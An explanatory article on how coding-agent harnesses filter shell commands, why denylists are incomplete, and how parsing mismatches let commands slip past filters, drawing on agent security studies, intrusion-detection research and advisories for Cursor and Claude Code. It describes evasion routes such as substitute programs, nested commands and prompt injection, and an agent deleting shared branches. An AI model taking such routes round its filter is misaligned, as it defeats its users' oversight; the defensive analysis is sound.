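# Exceptions and Signature Evasion in Pattern-Based Filters for AI Agent Actions

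## How rule-based filters check what an agent does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions such as reading files, editing code, running commands and fetching web pages. The model only produces text. Software called the harness gives the model context, turns its text into actions and returns the results. Many harnesses contain an action filter, a rule-based check that allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it for review before it runs. Allowed actions go to the executor, the program that carries them out, such as a shell, a database or a web server.

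Most published work on these filters concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents often run on a developer's own machine and act largely through the shell, a program that runs other programs in response to text commands. Shell commands are especially hard to filter because one line can do nearly anything the developer could do.

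### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the project's tests with `npm test`. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness first assembles instructions, repository content, the conversation so far and the definitions of the available tools. The model then plans a step and requests a tool. The harness authorizes the request, runs it, and adds the outcome to the context for the next turn.

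Anthropic documents six authorization checks, applied in order, for agents that use its software kit. Hooks, which are the developer's own scripts, run first and can refuse a call outright. Deny rules follow, then ask rules, then the permission mode, a session-wide setting that can, for instance, approve all file edits in the project. Allow rules come fifth. Any call still undecided goes to a function in the developer's application, which may ask a person. In the example, no hook blocks `npm test`, no deny or ask rule matches it, the default mode leaves it undecided, and an allow rule approves it. The shell then receives the text and runs the tests, and their output goes back to the model.

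Without the allow rule, a person has to decide. In the terminal version of Claude Code, the developer can answer yes, yes without asking again, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. Answering "yes without asking again" writes a new allow rule into a settings file, and that rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository. A filter therefore accumulates rules from individual approvals as well as from deliberate policy.

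None of this relies on the model's cooperation. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries, but the harness enforces the rules.

### Three lists, and what happens when they disagree

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, reduce the designs of several terminal agents to three lists. A denylist holds patterns for actions the agent must never take. An allowlist holds patterns for actions that may run without further review. Everything else goes on an ask-list and is escalated to a person or a second model for a decision. In this scheme, the denylist takes precedence over the other two lists.

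A deny rule is a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that takes a command *c* with its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist *L* blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule *r* in *L*. The rule checks the text of a command because the command's effects appear only when it runs. A command that nobody anticipated when writing *L* moves on to the other lists.

Products differ in which rule takes precedence when two rules match the same command. For example, a team might deny every command beginning with `git` but allow `git status`, which only reports a project's state. The table applies the documented rules of six products to that pair: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI (*Rules*), the Zed code editor (*Tool Permissions*), Docker's agent runtime (*Permissions*), the open-source agent OpenCode (*Permissions*), and Google's Gemini CLI (*Policy engine*).

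| Product | How it settles a conflict | Does `git status` run? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | No |
| Codex CLI | The strictest matching decision wins | No |
| Zed | Built-in rules, deny, confirm, allow, then defaults | No |
| Docker | Deny, then allow, then ask | No |
| OpenCode | The last matching rule wins | Only if the allow rule comes later in the list |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority number wins | Only if the allow rule has the higher number |

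Docker and Claude Code differ when an allow rule and an ask rule both match. Docker runs the command, while Claude Code asks the user first. In Gemini CLI, a rule's final priority is its tier number plus its own priority divided by 1,000. Users' rules are in tier 4 and administrators' rules are in tier 5, so an administrator's rule of priority 10 (5.010) overrides a user's rule of priority 999 (4.999).

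An exemption clause is a rule that excuses an input from a check it would otherwise face. Under deny-first, an allow rule can never exempt an input from a deny rule. This reduces the damage a careless allow rule can do, but the team in the example cannot write "no `git` except `git status`" and must list the forbidden subcommands one by one. OpenCode's scheme handles that request easily, but it makes the order of lines in a file matter for security. OpenCode also offers a separate layer of policies that can turn an approval into a refusal but never a refusal into an approval.

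Defaults can matter more than any of this. OpenCode prompts the user when no rule matches, but its shipped policy starts with a rule that allows every action on every resource, so this fallback rarely applies unless the user adds stricter rules. Zed asks for confirmation by default, and Gemini CLI allows read-only tools but asks before running shell commands or writing files.

### How a rule recognizes a command

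Prefix matching is the simplest method. Codex CLI treats a command as a list of words and compares the beginning of that list with the rule's pattern, word by word. A rule for `gh pr view` matches any command that begins with those three words. Each position in the pattern can hold one word or a set of alternatives.

Wildcards match more loosely. In a Claude Code rule, an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. A space before the asterisk changes what the rule covers, so `ls *` covers the file-listing command `ls` with any arguments, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program. OpenCode has a similar asterisk, plus a question mark that stands for exactly one character.

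Regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, give rule writers more control but also more ways to make mistakes. Zed uses them throughout. Its documentation includes a pattern that matches the deletion command `rm` as a separate word but not the "rm" in "storm". It also includes a warning that a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate actions. Gemini CLI converts a tool's arguments into JSON, a structured text format, and tests the expression against the result, so rule writers have to know what the converted text looks like.

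All three methods have difficulty when one line holds several commands. A parser helps by turning the line into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of its parts, so that the filter can judge each command separately. Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and it applies a deny rule if any part matches. Codex CLI splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by a few operators. If a script uses variables, redirection or other advanced features, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single item.

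*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compares what filters approve with what the shell then does. Of the eight coding agents it examines, five parse commands with tree-sitter, an open-source parsing library. The other three use a tokenizer, a hand-written parser and a set of regular-expression checks. All eight then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again in its own way.

### Two older relatives

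Intrusion detection systems compared inputs with signatures, patterns that mark an input as forbidden or suspicious, long before AI agents existed. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) described the products of their day as passive detectors that watch all the traffic on a network and search it for suspicious patterns. Like an action filter, such a detector has to predict from outside what another machine will do with an input, and Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic alone holds too little information for that. The main difference is that a passive detector raises an alarm while the traffic travels on to its target, whereas nothing reaches an agent's executor until the action filter has checked it. Vendors blurred this distinction by adding blocking to their detectors, and the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from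 NIST, the US standards agency, covers detection and prevention together.

A web application firewall resembles an agent filter more closely. It compares each request to a website with signatures of known attacks and can drop a request before the web server processes it. It also shares the agent filter's central difficulty, because the server interprets the request independently. But an agent filter can ask a person about a doubtful command, and a busy website can't do that for each doubtful request. Web requests also come from strangers, whereas an agent's commands come from a program that the user started and that runs with the user's permissions. The harness usually reports a refusal to the model, and Gemini CLI lets whoever writes a deny rule attach an explanation for the model to read. The model can then find a safer way to reach the same goal, or an unsafe one that the rules don't cover.

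### Why the filter cannot trust the agent

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as issue reports, web pages, documentation and the output of other programs. Anyone who can add text to these sources can try to plant instructions for the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which instructions in an issue's title led an agent to run shell commands. The demonstration used a copy of the workflow that the coding agent Cline used to sort issue reports.

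Chen and Lin build their threat model on this. Their attacker has no direct access to the machine but can dictate the commands that the agent proposes. The attacker also knows all the filter's rules, which is realistic because many projects store them in the same repository as the code. Chen and Lin treat everything upstream of the filter, including the model, as untrusted, and assume that everything downstream executes the commands it receives without further checks. Li assumes that the attacker controls the text the agent reads and the files in the project folder, and trusts the rest of the machine.

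An attacker who dictates every command is a worst case, and some models now resist injection well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of 72 attack scenarios that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic commissioned the test and its own models did better. The difference still matters to anyone writing a filter, because they often can't know which model it will be used with.

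An agent can also propose a dangerous command without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes: prompt injection, honest mistakes, overeagerness, and a model with goals of its own, which the company said it did not then see in practice. In one example of overeagerness from an internal incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. A filter receives the same proposed command whatever the cause.

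### False alarms, misses and checks that fail

Anthropic measures false alarms as the share of benign actions that a check blocks, and misses as the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, because a broader deny pattern catches more variants of the dangerous command but also more harmless commands. Agents act so often that even low rates produce many errors. Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 0.4% of benign calls in a sample of Anthropic's internal traffic. A false alarm is less disruptive when the check asks a person for approval, because the person can allow the action with a keypress and the step doesn't fail.

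When a check can't produce a result, a system that lets the input through fails open, and one that stops it fails closed. Ptacek and Newsham called passive detectors inherently fail-open, because traffic keeps flowing when the detector goes down. Designers of a gate can choose either behavior. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

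An "ask" rule works while somebody is there to answer. In unattended runs, Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny", and Claude Code has a mode that does much the same. Li reports that OpenCode's unattended mode instead approves the actions it would otherwise have asked about.

### How common the problem is

Li counted 171 public security advisories about shell approval bypasses between July 2025 and October 2026, after removing duplicates. One open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 113 of them. The other 58, or between three and four a month, are spread over ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Advisory counts depend on how hard people look and how readily a project publishes, so OpenClaw's two-thirds share doesn't prove that its filter is the worst. The 58 advisories for other agents are more informative, because they show that the problem isn't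 just one project's carelessness.

Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed, for ten security mechanisms, including command allowlists, command denylists, network isolation and read-only modes. Two researchers and three language models independently rated all 400 combinations, and a rating stood if at least three of the five agreed. Researchers settled the remaining 18 cases together. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83, and left 112 unresolved. Of the ratings for closed products, 53% were unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

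Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are opt-in, meaning users must switch them on. But this count includes auto-approval, one of the ten types, which removes confirmations and which Zhu and colleagues themselves class as a risk, so it is safer as an opt-in feature. Without its 30 entries, 26 of them opt-in, 83 of the remaining 175 mechanisms (47%) are opt-in. That is still about half, but slightly more of the protections are now on by default than opt-in. Read-only mode is the extreme case, with 30 of 31 implementations opt-in.

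### Approval fatigue

The three-list model depends on users reading the approval requests. Chen and Lin doubt that they do, citing the often-cited figure that users accept 93% of them. The figure comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode and refers to permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

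The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because an attentive user would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic's August 2026 article has better evidence. By then the acceptance rate had reached 97%, yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were clearly able to say no. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one ordinary prompt partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

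The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default, so it had a product to promote. People may well be more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start. The decline supports Chen and Lin's conclusion from the 93% that the ask-list largely becomes a second allowlist, leaving the denylist to provide most of the protection.

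Many users also write allow rules that prevent permission prompts. In June 2026, according to the same article, 49.5% of active users of the Claude Code terminal program had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programming-language interpreters, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

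## Why lists of forbidden commands are incomplete

Denylists have to provide most of the protection, but their rules check a command's text, while the people who write them care about its effect on the machine. A rule that blocks one program leaves available any others that can do the same thing. A program's effect can also vary greatly with its arguments and the files it finds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency. The build command looks ordinary, but during the build the dependency's script reads the user's private login key.

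Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. They traced the problem in 52 of the reports at least partly to a filter that checked a command's text rather than its effect. In 77, the harness restricted its own file-handling tools, but the agent could get around the restrictions through the shell. People tend to report failures that are dramatic or easy to notice, so the counts show that these gaps matter in practice but don't measure how often they cause harm.

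### What it means to block an operation

To measure the gap, researchers need to know what a denylist is supposed to stop. Rule writers rarely state this, so Chen and Lin infer it from the list itself. They define an operation *o* as a change in the state of some part of the machine, such as its files. A command performs *o* if running it takes the machine from state *s* to state *o*(*s*), regardless of how the program makes the change.

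Suppose a project keeps its passwords in `passwords.txt`, and the machine has three hypothetical programs. `textshow` prints a file, and `textpage` prints it one screen at a time. `wordtally` counts the words in a file and can print the file next to the count. The developer denies every `textshow` or `textpage` command that mentions `passwords.txt`, and both rules work as intended. An agent can still print the passwords by running `wordtally` on the file.

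In Chen and Lin's terms, a list blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it. It fully blocks the operation if it stops every such command on that machine, whatever the arguments, and incompletely blocks it if it stops at least one and misses at least one, as the developer's list does with printing the passwords. If the list stops no command that performs an operation, such as printing the project's README file, that doesn't count against the list, because the developer presumably didn't want to prevent the operation. A miss can happen without a bug, since `wordtally` works as designed and Chen and Lin assume that the filter matches its rules flawlessly.

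### 1,709 lists from real projects

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from settings files published on GitHub. The 1,000 lists for Claude Code are a random sample from more than 24,000 repositories. Another 573 are for OpenCode and 136 are for Codex. Most of the lists come from obscure projects, with 1,629 from projects that had fewer than 100 GitHub stars and only 11 from projects that had 1,000 or more.

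The study covers seven file operations: displaying a file on the screen, writing to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its permissions and changing its owner. Chen and Lin left out network access because testing it would have meant simulating servers. They also left out "running code" because it isn't a single change they could observe in the file system.

The researchers ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment based on a standard Debian Linux system, and compared the files before and after. To test for reading, they put a unique string in a file and checked whether it appeared in the command's output. To test for deletion, they checked whether the file was gone. They ignored warnings and error codes because a program can print a warning and still reveal a password.

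For each of seven operations, Chen and Lin calculated what share of the lists that blocked it missed at least one other way to perform it. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. It stayed above 44% for every operation when they split the lists by agent or by the project's popularity. The 11 projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rates on four of the seven operations, but that is too few projects to show that popular projects write better lists. Professionally maintained lists can also be incomplete. Chen and Lin found a gap in one that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code, and reported it to the company.

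Chen and Lin call their figures a lower bound because they confirmed every route they counted by running it, and their search probably missed others. But they also guess what each list was meant to prevent, and a wrong guess can make the failure rate too high. For example, a team might deny a package installer to keep its dependencies fixed. Because the installer creates files, the method counts the list as a failed attempt to stop file creation. Chen and Lin also treat lists meant to stop an agent from running code as lists against file operations such as deletion and creation. Some of the failure rates could therefore be lower if measured against what the lists were meant to do. This is less of a concern for narrow lists like the one in the password example, where hardly any other intention is plausible.

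### Why authors miss commands, and what a repair takes

Denylists may be incomplete because the people who write them don't know every command. If so, rarely used commands should get past denylists more often than common ones. Chen and Lin checked this against Debian's usage statistics and found that they do, although popularity made almost no difference for deletion. But rarity is only a proxy for ignorance, since someone may know a rare program and leave it off the list because an agent would hardly ever use it.

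Another possible cause is that list authors deliberately leave out multi-purpose commands, which have too many legitimate uses to forbid. The 35 commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 single-purpose commands. Chen and Lin take this as support for the explanation. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but it doesn't show that the omissions were deliberate, because a command that performs three operations has three chances to get past a list regardless of the author's intent.

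Chen and Lin rejected a third explanation, that the missed commands have functions nobody would guess from their usual purpose. They compared commands whose short community-written summary mentions an operation with commands whose summary doesn't. Of the first group, 40.1% got past some list by performing that operation, compared with 5.7% of the second, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But the second group includes all the programs that can't perform the operation, which lowers its rate. A fairer test would compare only commands that can perform it. The result does show that the summaries of many missed commands mention the relevant operation, and a list's author could have read them.

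Even someone who had read the documentation would have many commands to add to the list. The table gives Chen and Lin's count of how many more commands an incomplete list would need to fully block each operation on their test system.

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
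| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

A team that only wants to stop permission changes could plausibly complete its list of forbidden commands. Closing every gap in a list takes 180 more commands on average and up to 603. The figure of 217 for reading is safer to treat as approximate, because the comparison of single-purpose and multi-purpose commands covered only 144 commands for all seven operations together.

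Longer lists also cause more false alarms, because many of the missing programs have everyday uses. The list's author can write a narrower rule that applies only when the command mentions a sensitive file, but then has to anticipate every way a command could refer to that file.

### Altered attacks on network detectors

Researchers had measured a similar weakness in intrusion detection two decades earlier. Vendors wrote signatures for known exploits, which are inputs that take advantage of a program's flaws, but attackers could often alter an exploit and still have it work. In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) built a tool to measure how well signatures caught altered exploits. They chose ten published exploits against web, mail, file-transfer and other services, and tested two leading detectors, the open-source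 Snort and the commercial RealSecure.

The tool could generate between about a hundred and several hundred thousand variants of an exploit. It launched them at a machine running the vulnerable program and checked whether the attack had worked, for example by looking for a file that only a successful attack would create. Vigna and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, because a detector that raises no alarm on a harmless variant hasn't missed an attack. They compared the successful attacks with the detector's alarms and stopped testing an exploit once one working variant had gone undetected.

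Both detectors caught all ten exploits in their original form, but Snort missed a working variant of six, and RealSecure missed a working variant of nine. Vigna and colleagues warned against using these numbers to rank the two products, because they had searched only some of the possible variants. They also didn't measure false alarms, so the experiment can't show whether broader signatures would have been usable.

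Detectors had done better in earlier tests. Thor, a tool from a 2002 thesis at ETH Zurich, altered attacks in only one way, so a detector that handled that alteration passed every test. The testing group NSS had examined similar versions of Snort and RealSecure with many of the same alterations and judged both quite resistant. Vigna and colleagues attribute the difference to automation, because a program can try far more combinations than a person can.

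They attributed the narrow signatures to time pressure. When a new attack becomes public, vendors hurry to publish a signature, and a developer may write one that matches the known exploit rather than the underlying flaw.

The name of Vigna and colleagues' method is easily misunderstood because "mutation testing" in software engineering means planting faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. They altered the attacks, not the detectors.

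Chen and Lin used much the same method, in which they varied an action, ran it, confirmed its effect, and checked whether a rule matched. Vigna and colleagues varied the form of a single exploit, while Chen and Lin looked for different programs with the same effect. In both studies, a signature counts as incomplete if even one working alternative gets past it. This standard is strict, but it is fair when an attacker can keep trying.

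An attacker who can read a project's denylist has an easier task than Vigna and colleagues, who had to test signatures they could not read because few commercial vendors disclosed them.

### Cursor withdraws its denylist

The code editor Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, used to offer a denylist for its auto-run mode. The agent asked for approval before running any command that matched a list the user had written, and ran all others without asking. *The Denylist Delusion* (Naamneh and Gold, July 2025) reported four ways for a compromised agent to get past the list. Naamneh and Gold worked for Backslash, a security company that sells an extension to protect users of such editors.

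Cursor first replied that users should have written more thorough lists. Naamneh and Gold answered that no list could be thorough enough, because one of their four methods relied on respelling a command, which can be done in endless ways. They had a point about that method, but it exploited a weakness in how Cursor compared text, which better matching could have reduced. The gaps that Chen and Lin later measured would have remained even with perfect matching. To close those gaps by following Cursor's advice, each user would have had to find and add dozens or hundreds of commands.

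Cursor then told Naamneh and Gold that it would drop the denylist in version 1.3. Its *Changelog* for that version lists the removal "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement. Backslash's *Cursor IDE Security Best Practices & Tips* (2025) reports that the denylist was gone by the end of September, and rates the allowlist that replaced it as "Not Safe Enough". Cursor also tells users that it doesn't consider the allowlist a security control.

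Some users wanted the denylist back. In *Lack of denylist will bite someone sooner or later*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user asked for a way to block recursive deletion but allow single deletions. The user also objected to having to allow every `git` command one by one just to block `add` and `commit`. Cursor replied that it would consider the request.

Cursor still lets users forbid particular actions in other parts of the product. Its command-line tool accepts deny rules. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a setting that stops the editor's agent from deleting files automatically, and another that lets users say in plain English what they want to review. A second model applies those instructions, so they don't depend on matching exact text.

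### The case for denylists

The forum user was worried about accidents, which seem to be the more common problem. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 130 involved a model that took a wrong action by itself, and only 21 involved prompt injection. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably use an ordinary command, because it isn't trying to get past the filter, and rule writers think of ordinary commands first.

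Chen and Lin found that common commands are less likely to get past denylists, which partly supports this argument, but the pattern didn't hold for deletion. This exception matters because more lists in their dataset target deletion than any other operation, and deletion accounted for 39% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. A well-meaning agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another command.

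Denylists also work against attackers who don't adapt. Snort and RealSecure caught every exploit in its published form, so anyone who copied one would have set off an alarm. For agents, Zhu and colleagues found that denylists cut the success rate of a set of planted attacks from 41.7% to 1.3%, while the agents completed slightly more of their legitimate work. That result is compatible with Chen and Lin's high failure rates, because Zhu and colleagues measured how often particular attacks succeeded, while Chen and Lin asked whether any way around the list existed.

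A deny rule is one line in a settings file, produces the same result every time and needs no second model. It can also keep working after the user has switched off other checks. For example, in the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, deny rules apply even when the user has allowed every tool.

A team can use a denylist to stop commands of a certain form from running automatically, provided the filter parses them correctly. To prevent a certain effect, the team would have to list every command on the machine that can produce it. This may be feasible for changing permissions, but hardly for reading a file. Chen and Lin define full blocking by the commands available on a particular machine, so a complete list might become incomplete when a new program is installed, and coding agents often install programs.

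## When the filter and the executor read the same input differently

Even a complete denylist works only if the filter parses each command the way the executor does. The two are usually separate programs with separate parsers. In a parsing mismatch, they divide or interpret the same input differently, so the filter approves one action and the executor carries out another. An attacker who finds a mismatch can run even a program on the denylist, because the filter doesn't find it in the text.

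### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

Computers send data over a network in packets, small pieces that the receiving machine reassembles in order. An intrusion detection system must also reassemble them before it can search for signatures. Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker can make the two reassembled versions differ, and illustrated this with a stream of packets that carry one letter each.

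Suppose the signature is the word ATTACK. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds a packet that carries the letter X and has a subtle defect. The target machine discards this packet but the detector accepts it, so the target receives ATTACK while the detector reconstructs ATXTACK, which doesn't match the signature. In an evasion attack, the attacker sends the second A in a packet that the target accepts and the detector rejects. The target again receives ATTACK, but the detector reconstructs ATTCK.

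Insertion works when the detector accepts input that the target rejects, and evasion works in the opposite case. Making the detector stricter therefore prevents some insertion attacks but can make evasion possible. To prevent both, the detector has to process input exactly as the target does, and a detector that monitors a whole network has to do this for every machine on it.

Denial of service is a cruder method, in which the attacker crashes the detector or gives it more work than it can handle, then attacks the target unobserved. A detector is easy to overload because it has to follow the traffic of every other machine on the network, and the attacker can choose the kind of traffic that takes longest to process. Some detectors could also block the address an attack seemed to come from. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that an attacker could forge an attack from an address the network depended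 on, causing the detector to block that address.

### Tests of four detectors

Ptacek and Newsham tested three popular commercial detectors, RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3, and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), a monitoring engine that can serve as one. They sent a well-known web server attack that all four products recognized, keeping its text unchanged but varying how the packets carried it. A target machine received the same packets and printed what arrived, which showed whether the attack text had got through.

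The suite had 27 tests, two of them baseline checks. None of the four products detected the attack in any test that split packets into fragments, although fragmentation is an ordinary part of how the internet works. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could elude all four products completely. They also warned against counting failed tests as a score, because a single bug could cause a whole group of failures. NetRanger's results are incomplete because it came only with its own hardware, so they had to test it over the internet at an organization that already used it.

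The results also illustrate the conflict between strict and lenient checking. In the insertion tests, RealSecure and NFR accepted all three kinds of invalid packet, which the target discarded, while SessionWall-3 correctly rejected them. But in the one test labeled as evasion, which put the attack text in a valid but unusual place, RealSecure and NFR detected the attack and SessionWall-3 didn't. This is what the argument predicts, though one test is weak evidence.

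### What the traffic doesn't contain

Many of these faults were easy to fix. For example, a detector that accepts damaged packets can verify the checksum, a number that reveals the damage. Other cases are harder because the packets don't contain the information the detector needs. Ptacek and Newsham call a question about a packet ambiguous if answering it requires a second source of information.

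Overlapping fragments are an example. If two fragments cover the same position in a message but contain different letters, the receiving machine has to choose which to keep. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some overlaps. Ptacek and Newsham give a set of fragments that becomes ATTACK on Windows NT and Solaris but ATTACH on most other systems. Even with perfect copies of the fragments, a detector can't determine which word the target will receive without information about the target's operating system.

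Even then, the detector sometimes can't tell which packets the target will process. Each packet has a limit on how many routers may forward it, so it can pass the detector and expire before reaching the target. A machine that has run out of memory will discard packets it would normally accept, and nothing in the traffic shows that it has run out.

An action filter is in a better position because it usually runs on the same machine as the executor, and it can look at files and settings before it decides. But the text of a command, like a packet, doesn't contain everything needed to predict its effect. Li notes that how a shell expands a command depends on the files and variables present when the command runs.

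### Web firewalls that lose track of a request

Web application firewalls usually protect a known application, but parsing mismatches still affect them. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five firewalls, namely AWS, Azure, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare and the open-source ModSecurity. Each was tested in front of applications built with web frameworks, the libraries that receive and parse requests. The seven frameworks were Express, Node.js's HTTP module, Flask, FastAPI, Gin, Laravel and Spring Boot.

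Akhavani and colleagues left the attack text unchanged and altered what surrounded it, such as headers, separators and field names, whereas many earlier evasion techniques disguised the text itself. They had already confirmed that the firewalls' standard rules blocked the attack in a normal request, so if an altered request got through, the firewall had probably failed to find the attack text. A fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, produced 373,670 requests in JSON, XML and multipart, the format websites use for forms with file uploads.

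A request containing a multipart form declares the marker that separates the form's parts. In one of the paper's examples, the request declares this marker in more than one way. The firewall uses one declaration and reads only harmless text, while the framework uses another and reads the attack.

An altered request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and its attack text reached the application intact. To test this, each application parsed the requests it received and stored the contents, which a script then checked. Without this check, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, because firewalls let through many malformed requests that no framework can use. Vigna and colleagues had discarded broken exploits for the same reason.

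Akhavani and colleagues then reduced each bypass to the alterations it needed and removed duplicates. This left 1,207 bypasses, of which 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart and 299 used XML. Every framework was vulnerable to at least one. The abstract lists all five firewalls as bypassed, but according to the results table and discussion, no bypass succeeded against AWS.

The bypass counts by format are a poor guide to which format is riskiest, because they count each pair of firewall and framework separately, and one underlying disagreement can appear many times. JSON has the most bypasses but only five kinds of alteration, compared with seven for XML and twelve for multipart. Only two of the firewalls, Cloudflare's and ModSecurity, supported XML.

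A site can be exposed through a format that its own pages never use. Akhavani and colleagues looked at password-reset pages on 100 fairly popular websites and had to exclude about half. Most of the remaining sites sent their forms in a simpler format than multipart, but more than 90% accepted both formats.

### Why firewalls let malformed requests through

Most firewalls fail open, according to Akhavani and colleagues, allowing malformed requests because they can't parse them. A firewall that strictly followed the published standards could have stopped all the bypasses. To demonstrate this for multipart requests, the researchers built a normalizer, which rewrites or rejects irregular requests.

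They don't blame the vendors, though, because vendors have to balance security against keeping their customers' sites working. Real websites have compatibility problems and special requirements, and a firewall that rejected every irregular request might block a site's own older software along with the attackers.

This explanation comes from the researchers. In their reported responses, the vendors largely acknowledged the problem. Google classed it as "Insecure by Default" and paid a bounty, and Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and began work on a fix. ModSecurity's developers and Microsoft also acknowledged the bypasses, and Microsoft said it was replacing the affected rules with a newer set. The AWS result suggests that a major vendor can close these gaps. But the study didn't compare how many legitimate requests each firewall blocked, so it's unclear whether AWS's customers get more false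 alarms as a result.

### Nested commands in Cursor and Claude Code

Command substitution lets shell users put one command inside another. The shell runs the inner command first and inserts its output into the outer one. A filter that examines only the outer command may approve both because the outer one is harmless, even if the inner one is not.

Cursor's allowlist had this flaw until version 1.3, which fixed it and also dropped the denylist. According to *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a nested command could run without approval even if it wasn't on the list. By default, Cursor then asked for approval of every command, so the flaw affected only users who had switched to an allowlist. To exploit it, an attacker had to get instructions to the agent, for instance through indirect prompt injection.

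The allowlist had another gap. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes how versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0 missed a nested command if it used a shorthand that the shell expands into separate words before running it. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on July 29, 2025, three days before the NVD published the earlier one, and confirmed the fix on November 5. In its reply, Cursor called the allowlist "best-effort" and recommended its sandbox instead.

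Neither advisory explains how Cursor repaired its code, but the sequence is what one would expect if the fix in version 1.3 covered only particular ways of nesting a command and not the shell's whole grammar. With a fix like that, each construct the filter doesn't recognize has to be found and fixed separately, and in this case the fix took more than three months.

Claude Code had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54795. An error in command parsing let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt, according to *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) in the GitHub Advisory Database. The bypass used `echo`, which normally just prints text. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker needed a way to get untrusted content into the model's context. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20 and forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

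The open-source agent OpenClaw shows what happens when such reports accumulate. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run, up from 46 in a February snapshot. (Li's higher count for OpenClaw covers a longer period.)

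Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 77 to one assumption, that a filter can work out which command will run by analyzing the text. Security researchers had violated this assumption in several unrelated ways. A command can continue over several lines, one program can contain many others, and programs often accept abbreviated options. Of these, only line continuation makes the filter and the shell split a command into words differently. In the other two cases, a filter could split the line correctly and still be wrong about what the program would do.

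### How ParseGap measures disagreement

Li built ParseGap to measure how often filters and shells disagree, which advisories can't show. It uses differential testing, giving the same input to two programs and comparing the results. ParseGap passes each command to the unmodified checker from one of the eight coding agents and records the decision. Separately, it runs the command in Bash 5.2, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container without network access. It records which programs start and which files change, and resets the project folder before the next test.

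The formal definition of a violation combines the two results. Li treats a filter *G* as a parser followed by a set of rules, so that its decision on a command *s* is

*d*(*s*) = *rules*(*parse*(*s*)),

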